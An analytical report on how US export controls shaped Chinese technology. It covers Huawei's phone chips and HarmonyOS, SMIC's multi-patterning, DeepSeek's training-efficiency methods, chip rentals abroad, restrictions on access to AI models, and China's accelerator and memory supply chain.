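By 2025 Huawei was spending 46% more on R&D than in 2019, but it might have done so without the sanctions. Its revenue grew by about 14% a year from 2017 to 2020. If revenue had then grown by 7% a year and Huawei had kept spending 15.3% of it on R&D, its R&D budget in 2025 would have been about 191 billion yuan, almost exactly what it spent. Huawei already sold so many phones that 7% may be too high an estimate, and with slower growth the sanctions would look more like a spur to R&D. Either way, Huawei protected its research budget when its sales fell sharply, which many companies would not have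 done.

### Stockpiles, an operating system and new parts

Huawei first responded by stockpiling chips, which it used in products for months after the September 2020 deadline. One was the Kirin 9000, a phone processor that TSMC made on its 5-nanometre process, then the most advanced in production.

The company also replaced Google's software. It announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019 and began moving its phones to it in 2021. The early phone versions used open-source Android code and could run Android apps, so customers could switch easily. By the end of 2021, more than 220 million Huawei devices used HarmonyOS. HarmonyOS 5, released in 2024, dropped the Android code, so developers had to rewrite their apps.

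This version has spread more slowly. By the end of 2025, 36 million devices ran HarmonyOS 5 or 6, and Huawei's app store offered more than 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). 24 часа reports over 90 million HarmonyOS devices in October 2026, presumably counting only the newer versions. HarmonyOS is a real alternative to Android in China, but breaking with Android took five years and repeated a lot of work Google had already done.

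Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had also found Chinese substitutes for more than 13,000 parts and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. In 2026 the company claimed that its newest phone chip contained no American-made components, according to Amir's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components* (2026). Even if that is true, Chinese foundries still print their advanced chips mainly on machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose light sources come from a Californian supplier, Cymer.

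### How to make a 7-nanometre chip with older machines

The phone that Huawei unveiled during Raimondo's visit in August 2023 ran on the Kirin 9000S, a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese foundry SMIC. "7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation and does not measure any part of the chip. The finest wires in such a chip are roughly 40 nanometres apart from centre to centre.

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The wavelength of the light limits how close together the lines can be:

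$$p_{\min} = 2k_1\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

In this formula, p is the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength, and NA measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, so its theoretical limit is about 20 nanometres. Only ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell them to China. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres, with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer that raises the NA to 1.35. Their limit is about 71 nanometres.

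SMIC therefore has to build up a fine pattern from several coarse ones, a technique called multi-patterning. One common method works like this:

1. Engineers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and print lines 80 nanometres apart, which a DUV machine can do.
2. They cover the lines with a thin layer of another material, then etch it back until it remains only on the sides of each line.
3. They remove the original lines. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls are 40 nanometres apart.
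4. They use the walls as a stencil to etch the pattern into the layer below.
5. They print again with another mask to cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

Repeating the second and third steps halves the distance again. Engineers can also split a pattern among several masks and print them one after another, each shifted slightly from the last, but a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin the chip.

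Printing advanced chips on older machines takes longer, as Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explain in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 printing steps, and on older machines about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. With four exposures, twelve layers take 48 passes instead of 12. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that a Chinese factory uses one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

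Each extra step can also ruin chips. If each of the 36 additional passes ruined 1% of the chips, only 70% would survive. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which pushes the same technique further, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that as few as 20% of its chips work. They want tighter controls on DUV machines, so they have reason to stress how much China can make with them, but these figures suggest that its output is limited.

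Multi-patterning is an old technique that TSMC used on DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018, including HiSilicon's Kirin 980. TSMC then moved to EUV to reduce the number of exposures. Huawei's 2023 phone chip was therefore of the same generation as the one TSMC had made for it five years earlier, and was made by broadly the same method. SMIC's achievement was to make it without TSMC's experience, and its engineers have since gone further.

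### LogicFolding

SMIC made the Kirin 9030 with its newer N+3 process. The research firm SemiAnalysis took the chip apart and found that its finest wires were 32.5 nanometres apart. According to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, that is closer than in Intel's 18A, one of the most advanced processes in production. But SMIC was still 38% behind Intel in transistor density, because density also depends on the size and layout of the transistors. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported that the chip was still much less power-efficient than foreign rivals.

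Huawei's response is to stack a chip's circuits. In May 2026, He Tingbo, who runs its semiconductor business, presented a design called LogicFolding at a conference in Shanghai. It arranges a chip's logic, the circuits that do the calculating, in two layers instead of one, according to TechNode's *Huawei's Mate 90 series expected to debut new Kirin chip this autumn* (2026). He Tingbo also proposed a "Tau Scaling Law", under which engineers would try to shorten the time a signal takes to cross a chip rather than the length of its transistors.

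Stacking circuits in layers shortens the wires between them, so signals take less time and energy. On a square chip with 10-millimetre sides, a signal that follows the grid of wires between opposite corners travels 20 millimetres. If the same circuits fill two layers, each side shrinks to about 7.1 millimetres and the longest path drops to 14.1 millimetres, plus the tiny vertical distance between layers. Huawei joins the layers with hybrid bonding, which fuses the copper contacts on two chips directly and allows far more connections than solder does.

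In May Huawei claimed that the new design was 41% more power-efficient than its single-layer predecessor and nearly 13% faster at its peak, according to The Standard's *Huawei bets on speed over shrinking transistors to sidestep US chip sanctions*. Huawei also claimed a 55% increase in transistor density, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* (2026). The first chip to use the design, the Kirin 9050 Pro, came out on 1 October in the Mate 90 Pro Max phone. 24 часа reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, which is only 28% above the Kirin 9030 Pro's, although Huawei may have used a different baseline for the 55% figure.

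Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, calls the Kirin 9050 Pro the first mass-produced flagship phone chip to fully integrate logic folding. That description is doubtful. 聯合新聞網's *華為麒麟9050 Pro拆開後被發現「此事」*, a Taiwanese news report on an analysis by the firm Kurnal Insights, says one layer of the chip does all the computing and the other holds cache, the fast memory that keeps data close to the processor. So Huawei seems to have moved the memory onto its own layer without folding the logic.

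Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, compares the chip to 3D V-Cache, which the American chip designer AMD has sold since 2022. The Taiwanese report also calls combining layers from two generations of manufacturing unprecedented, but AMD did that in 2023. Huawei deserves some credit, since stacking is harder in a phone, which has no fan to cool the chip.

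The stack also uses nearly twice as much silicon as the 122-square-millimetre Kirin 9030S, because each layer measures about 121 square millimetres. Huawei has put it only in its most expensive phones, and analysts still consider yield and heat unsolved problems for mass production. Anshel Sag, an analyst quoted in *Huawei's 'LogicFolding' chip tech aims to close the gap amid US sanctions*, had complained in May that "none of Huawei's magical chip breakthroughs have actually been scalable". He also rejected Huawei's target of matching 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, which would put Huawei only three years behind TSMC's plans.

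The chip itself is good, though it trailed the best Apple and Qualcomm chips on standard benchmarks in tests described in a Vietnamese news report, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max và chip Kirin 9050 Pro*. While running the game *Genshin Impact* at a smooth frame rate, the whole phone drew only about 4.2 watts, roughly the same as the iPhone 17 Pro Max. This efficiency advantage shrank considerably in games that developers had not rewritten for HarmonyOS. One well-adapted game is weak evidence of efficiency in other work, but the result does suggest that good design can hide part of a manufacturing gap.

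### What Huawei would have done anyway

Much of this work began before the sanctions. In a 2012 talk to Huawei's researchers, Ren defended developing an operating system and chips as insurance in case American suppliers one day refused to sell. HiSilicon had been designing chips since 2004. The day after the May 2019 listing, He Tingbo told its staff that the backup chips they had spent years developing would now go into use. The threat of a cutoff had therefore influenced Huawei's research long before 2019. These preparations don't count as a response to the 2019 sanctions, but they may count as a response to American power over the supply of technology, which Ren already feared.

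The sanctions turned the backups into products. Without them, Huawei would have had little reason to give up Google's apps abroad or ask developers to write for a third operating system, and even less reason to pay SMIC for chips that TSMC could make better and more cheaply. SMIC gained a large customer that could not go elsewhere, much as French cotton mills did under Napoleon's blockade. This probably accelerated Chinese chipmaking by several years, which also matters for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

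The effect on the frontier should be measured against what HiSilicon could have designed with continued access to TSMC. In 2020 its Kirin 9000 and Apple's newest phone chip were made on the same 5-nanometre process. Apple and Qualcomm have since moved to 3 nanometres or smaller, while Lee still puts SMIC's best process in the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC reached in 2018. HiSilicon, one of the few companies able to design phone chips at the frontier, now has to use manufacturing several years behind it.

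Defence24 presents LogicFolding as evidence that the controls pushed China towards more innovative designs. Of Huawei's inventions, it is the most likely to have been prompted by the controls, because a company with access to TSMC's newest process would have felt less pressure to stack a phone chip in 2026. But the industry was already moving towards stacking, as AMD's products show. The sanctions probably brought stacking to phones sooner, but without them Huawei would have had better layers to stack.

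### Who has taken up these inventions abroad

HarmonyOS is the technology most open to use outside China, because Huawei donated its core code to a Chinese open-source foundation. The Eclipse Foundation in Brussels hosts Oniro, an operating system built on that code, though Huawei helped start the project. Phone makers outside China have kept using Android, which already has the apps their customers want. SMIC's version of multi-patterning is even less useful to foreign foundries, because they can buy EUV machines.

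LogicFolding could spread more widely. Huawei has published a technical paper on how it bonds the layers, according to TechNews' *不靠 EUV 也能獨自升級！華為公開新論文* (2026). To use the method, other companies would need design software that can plan a circuit across two layers. Handel Jones, a semiconductor consultant, told a panel at the Shanghai conference that Huawei's approach would dramatically change what such software has to do. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype of this software, according to TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026).

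Uptake has therefore been limited to China so far, but the first phone with the chip is only days old. If the Mate 90 Pro Max shows that a stacked processor can stay cool in a phone, Apple and Qualcomm could try the same with TSMC's much better transistors. Huawei would have contributed a demonstration rather than a new technique, since TSMC already bonds AMD's stacked chips.

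## Efficient training methods developed in Chinese labs under chip controls

Training methods spread more easily than Huawei's substitutes for foreign chips and software, so people who argue that chip controls speed up AI everywhere often cite DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023. Its V3 model came close to the best American models in December 2024, and DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost under $6 million.

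### What the chip controls left on sale

The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for China that did AI training calculations as fast as the flagship H100 but had links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the test on links, which ended sales of the H800.

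| Date | What Washington changed | What Chinese developers could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted chips with both high speed and fast links | H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Restricted fast chips whatever their links | H20, with about 15% of the H100's speed |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an accelerator, and more chipmaking tools | H20 |
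| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Rented chips abroad |
| Mid to late 2025 | Let H20 sales resume, then approved the faster H200 | H20 and H200, if Beijing allowed them in |
| November 2026 | Required a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Small rentals, and H200s if Beijing allowed them in |

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that approving H200 exports would cut the performance gap between Nvidia's controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. But Beijing then discouraged imports, so few Chinese labs benefited.

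Renting chips abroad remained possible for much longer. The October 2023 rule barred shipments of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention renting, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Officials had also advised that a company selling computing capacity was not exporting anything, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along, but for three years Chinese labs could reasonably believe that renting was legal.

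The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the November 2026 rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. The rule applies when a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

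Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that work as one system. Operators already above it have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the rule does not yet clearly cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems.

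### How DeepSeek saves memory and calculations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates each token from the earlier ones using a calculation called attention. Many attention "heads" run in parallel, and each needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, used to calculate how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Developers keep these lists in memory to avoid recalculating them, but this cache grows with the length of the text.

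DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in May 2024, shrinks the cache in three steps:

1. The model compresses its internal representation of each token, h, into a short list of numbers, c.
2. It stores only c and a few numbers that record the token's position.
3. When the heads need keys and values, it reconstructs them from c.

$$c = W_{\text{down}}\,h, \qquad k = W_K\,c, \qquad v = W_V\,c$$

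The three W tables are part of the model, so the model learns during training which information to keep. In V3, each token's compressed keys and values take 576 numbers per layer, compared with 32,768 without compression.

Few developers would store the full set, though, since Google researchers had already found ways for heads to share keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with two models that use such sharing. V3's cache took 70 kilobytes per token, against 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 would need about 7 gigabytes and Meta's model about 52, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that latent attention shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%.

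V3 also uses only a small part of its network for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Much of each layer consists of 256 small sub-networks, or experts. The model scores them for each token and runs the token through the eight with the highest scores, plus one that every token uses. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for LLaMA 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

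This design wastes chips if a few experts process most of the data while the others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to the score used to select each expert. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

DeepSeek's third saving came from using less precise numbers. Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers. 8-bit numbers take half the memory and in theory double the speed of the main calculations, but an 8-bit format can represent only 256 values. Developers scale a large table of numbers so that its biggest entry fits, which means one extreme entry can push the small ones towards zero.

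DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. Its H800s rounded off too much when adding up 8-bit products, causing errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total into a more precise format after every 128 additions. In trials on smaller models, the loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its level in 16-bit training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

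### Working around the H800's slower links

Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. The expert design adds to this communication because a token's experts can be on several servers. DeepSeek found that V3 would spend about as much time on communication as on calculation. If the chips did the two in turn, they would be calculating only about half the time.

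DeepSeek avoided most of the communication delay with a schedule called DualPipe, which makes a chip calculate on one batch of text while it sends and receives data for another. DualPipe also feeds batches in from both ends of the chain of chips, which cuts the idle time when a training step starts and finishes. The drawback is that the system has to keep two copies of the model's parameters.

DeepSeek also changed the model to suit the network. Servers in its cluster exchange data about four times more slowly than chips within a server do. V3 therefore picks each token's experts from at most four servers instead of eight. The system sends the token once to each of those servers, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level instructions that set aside 20 of each H800's processing units for this traffic, which made those units unavailable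 for training calculations.

DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single calculation among several chips and needs very fast links between them. Zhao and colleagues say the H800's slow links made the technique inefficient.

### Sparse attention and Moonshot's optimizer

Even with a compressed cache, standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which uses sparse attention. A small component that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about 2% of a 100,000-token document. The method therefore saves the most compute on long documents. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model, though a price cut is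 only indirect evidence of lower costs.

Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, improved a different part of training, the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the changes, so that a few strong patterns do not overwhelm weaker ones.

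The Muon optimizer had worked well on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot published two changes that made it work on larger ones, and reported that Muon needed about half as many operations as AdamW to reach the same quality. Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that also uses DeepSeek's latent attention.

### Which methods the controls prompted

| Method | Reported saving | Earlier work | Response to a limit the controls put on the chip? |
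|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Up to 93.3% less cache | Google's shared keys and values, 2019 and 2023 | No |
| Mixture of experts | About a tenth of LLaMA 3.1 405B's operations | Google, 2017–2021 | No |
| 8-bit training | Half the memory for most calculations | Nvidia and academic researchers | No |
| Communication scheduling | Most of the waiting time | Schedules from Singapore and Switzerland | Partly |
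| Sparse attention | Prices cut by more than half | OpenAI, 2019 | No |
| Muon at large scale | About half the training operations | Jordan, 2024 | No |

Only the communication scheduling addresses a weakness that the controls created in the chip. Even its link to the controls is partial, because DeepSeek worked hardest to reduce traffic between servers, where an H100 cluster has much the same network. The technical report also found DualPipe more efficient than older schedules when communication is light. Without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have used tensor parallelism and put less work into low-level instructions, but it would still have needed something like DualPipe.

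The H800 had as much memory as the H100, so the controls did not create the problem that latent attention solves. They also did not cause the rounding errors in 8-bit training, which affect the H100 too. Nvidia had already announced that its next generation of chips would support scaling in small groups, so DeepSeek and Nvidia arrived at similar solutions independently.

A general shortage of chips could still have pushed DeepSeek towards all of these methods, since savings matter more when compute is scarce. But a lab with plenty of chips would want them too. Evidence that the shortage led to additional innovation therefore has to come from when the methods were developed, or from what the inventors say about their motives.

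### Liang and Amodei on DeepSeek's savings

Liang told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". The controls clearly limited how much compute DeepSeek had.

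In the same interview, however, Liang traced latent attention to a young researcher who had studied how attention designs evolved and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work. Liang also estimated that Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs for the same result. He attributed half of the gap to model design and training and half to less efficient use of data. If he was right, much of DeepSeek's later progress on efficiency was catching up with methods that foreign labs had kept secret.

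Dario Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was on the normal cost trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, 7 to 10 months before V3 and 9 to 12 months before the essay. Counting up to the date of the essay, Amodei expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third to a quarter as much. He judged V3 worse by the equivalent of another factor of two in cost, so he expected it to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

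Suppose the older model cost $40 million. An eighth of that is $5 million, close to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported. But if costs fall fourfold a year, $40 million would fall only to between $13 million and $18 million over the 7 to 10 months between the two models. Amodei's allowance for V3's lower quality halves that to between $6 million and $9 million, which would put V3 one to four months ahead of the trend. Without the allowance, V3 would be seven to ten months ahead, so the dispute depends largely on how much worse V3 was.

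Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. DeepSeek's figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and it leaves out earlier research and experiments. Amodei has not published Anthropic's costs in detail, and he supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. V3 would look further ahead of this slower trend, but nearly all of that period came before the controls, so labs were already getting much more efficient without them.

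Comparisons with LLaMA 3.1 405B make DeepSeek-V3 look more exceptional than it was. Meta used about 31 million H100 hours to train its model, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took. But Meta had chosen not to use mixture of experts, a method that Google had published years earlier and that the French company Mistral had used in a successful model released in 2023.

The shortage also slowed DeepSeek's research. Zhao and colleagues describe testing new techniques on small models because testing each one at full scale would have cost too much. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. The engineers have a reason to want more chips, but their accounts fit what DeepSeek published.

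### Rented and smuggled chips

Many Chinese labs were also less short of compute than one would expect under the controls. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 chips rented abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, most of it in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and in April it had estimated the rented share of all compute at more than a third.

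The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to a separate report in Hindustan Times. Renting is easier to measure than smuggling, because the large data centres abroad show up in satellite images and company accounts. But both estimates imply that controls on sales to China did not affect a large part of its supply.

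ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese labs had trained six leading models on Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The labs could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. Some of the efficiency that people credit to scarcity may therefore come from better chips.

V3 is stronger evidence that scarcity spurs innovation, because DeepSeek reported training it on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. But Amodei's essay cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including restricted ones. DeepSeek's parent company had also bought about 10,000 chips of the previous generation before the controls began. A lab with that many chips is short of compute only compared with the largest American labs.

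The supply of rented compute may now be shrinking. Shortly before the new rule, Nvidia told its overseas cloud partners that Chinese customers could no longer take up most of their capacity. The black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). ChinaTalk's model predicts that for every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops, China's supply of advanced compute would be slightly over a month behind by the end of 2028. However, enforcement is uncertain, and the recommendation-system exemption could be a large loophole. Methods that Chinese labs publish in 2027 will be better evidence of the effects of scarcity than V3 was.

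### Who uses these methods outside China

Developers outside China have adopted several of the methods:

- Mistral Large 3, which the French company released in December 2025, has nearly the same architecture as V3, including latent attention.
- Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025, was the company's first release to use mixture of experts, and Meta trained the largest version with 8-bit numbers. Mark Zuckerberg had said in January that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances, but Meta could also have learned both techniques from American work.
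- Arcee, a small American developer, trained its Trinity Large model with Muon.
- The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built the reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 models on a method from DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, and DeepSeek's version avoids training a second model to estimate how good they are.
- Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore, whose earlier schedule DeepSeek had built on, published a simpler version of DualPipe that needs only one copy of the parameters. DeepSeek then added it to its own code.

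Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Reusing the finished model as well as the methods saved Cursor the cost of training one from scratch.

These examples show that the methods spread, but none of the models was the world's best when it was released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely disclose how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much they borrowed. Outsiders can examine only the models whose parameters the companies have published. OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, uses mixture of experts. Neither it nor Google's Gemma 3 uses latent attention, and both use the older technique of sharing keys and values. This is weak evidence about the companies' best models, which may have a different design.

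Frontier labs were already using some of the ideas. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind OpenAI's own reasoning model, o1, which had come out four months earlier. Other developers learned from R1 how to build such a model, but OpenAI had little to learn from those ideas. OpenAI depended even less on Chinese labs for Muon, because it hired Jordan soon after he introduced the method.

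### When Washington and the labs cut off the models

American developers have also restricted access to their models, partly to stop distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a lab short of compute benefit from computation another lab has already done. OpenAI blocked its developer service in China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control in September 2025.

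In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Only Anthropic could see the account data, and it had a commercial interest in the accusation. American labs had tightened their defences further by late 2026. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, told AFP that the new chip rule and the limits on distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

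The US government restricted AI models directly in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. The requirement applied to allies and to foreigners working in the United States. Reports suggested that officials acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking.

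Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Nobody could have invented a substitute in less than three weeks. The letter could not have prompted Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months. The letter had more effect on foreign governments' plans. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

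Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to American control of satellite navigation, which led Europe, Russia and China to fund their own systems at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Much of that money paid for a capability that already existed, and a rush to build national AI models could similarly use up scarce chips and researchers.

Chinese labs have so far responded to the tighter limits mostly by looking for other compute. Some are exploring the use of data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious Chinese ties, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are turning to Chinese-made chips. Labs that lose access to American models can still distil from their own. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. But a lab has to train its own model first, which takes the compute it is short of.

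## A second supply chain for AI chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they use. If US controls pushed China into building a full alternative, buyers everywhere could end up with more chips. AI progress could then speed up even if no Chinese invention reached an American laboratory. To build that alternative, China would need its own chip designers, foundries, memory makers and software, and it is much further behind in some of these than in others.

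### Chip design

Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators and sells them under the name Ascend. Epoch AI (2026) puts the current model, the Ascend 950, at about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 in calculations with 4-bit numbers.

The Ascend's lower price makes up part of the difference. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can generate responses, so an Ascend can be a reasonable purchase for that work.

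In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). Huawei plans further generations in 2028 and 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the one before. Epoch AI still expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030, because Nvidia is improving its chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the speed gap will widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

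Huawei also has domestic rivals. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Zhenwu supposedly matches Nvidia's H20. At least nine Chinese companies, including Baidu and Cambricon, have shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips each.

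### SMIC's factories

The foundry SMIC makes Huawei's chips on older machines by exposing each wafer repeatedly. Its newest process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC also gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

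These losses grow quickly with size, because one fault can ruin a whole piece of silicon. In the simplest model, the share of pieces that work is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where A is the area of a piece and D is the average number of faults per unit of area. Suppose a wafer has 0.2 faults per square centimetre. Then 45% of pieces measuring 400 square millimetres work, but only 26% of those measuring 665. The Ascend 950 contains two pieces of about the smaller size, while its predecessor, the 910C, contains two of the larger. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because it now depends on SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's pieces reportedly came from TSMC despite the US rules.

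SMIC aims to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometre chips fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the state newspaper *Global Times*, gives SMIC's capacity as 1.12 million wafers a month, a figure that is measured in smaller wafers and includes all of SMIC's older kinds of chip.

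Even 20,000 wafers a month should be enough for the Ascends Huawei plans to make. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If only a fifth of them worked, 750,000 Ascend 950s would take a little over 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,500 a month. Phone processors compete for the same production lines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) reported that SMIC gave Ascends a fairly small share because phone chips were better business. Still, SMIC could make more Ascends than Huawei can equip with memory.

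### Memory

Thousands of vertical wires join the memory chips in an HBM stack. A fault in any layer can spoil the stack, so small differences in the quality of each layer have a large effect on how many stacks work. If a manufacturer adds each of eight layers correctly 96% of the time, 72% of its stacks work, compared with 25% if it succeeds 84% of the time.

Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the HBM3 memory made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is usable. South Korean companies began shipping HBM3 in 2022. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, 25–30% of CXMT's stacks work when they come off the production line, and some of those then fail the final checks.

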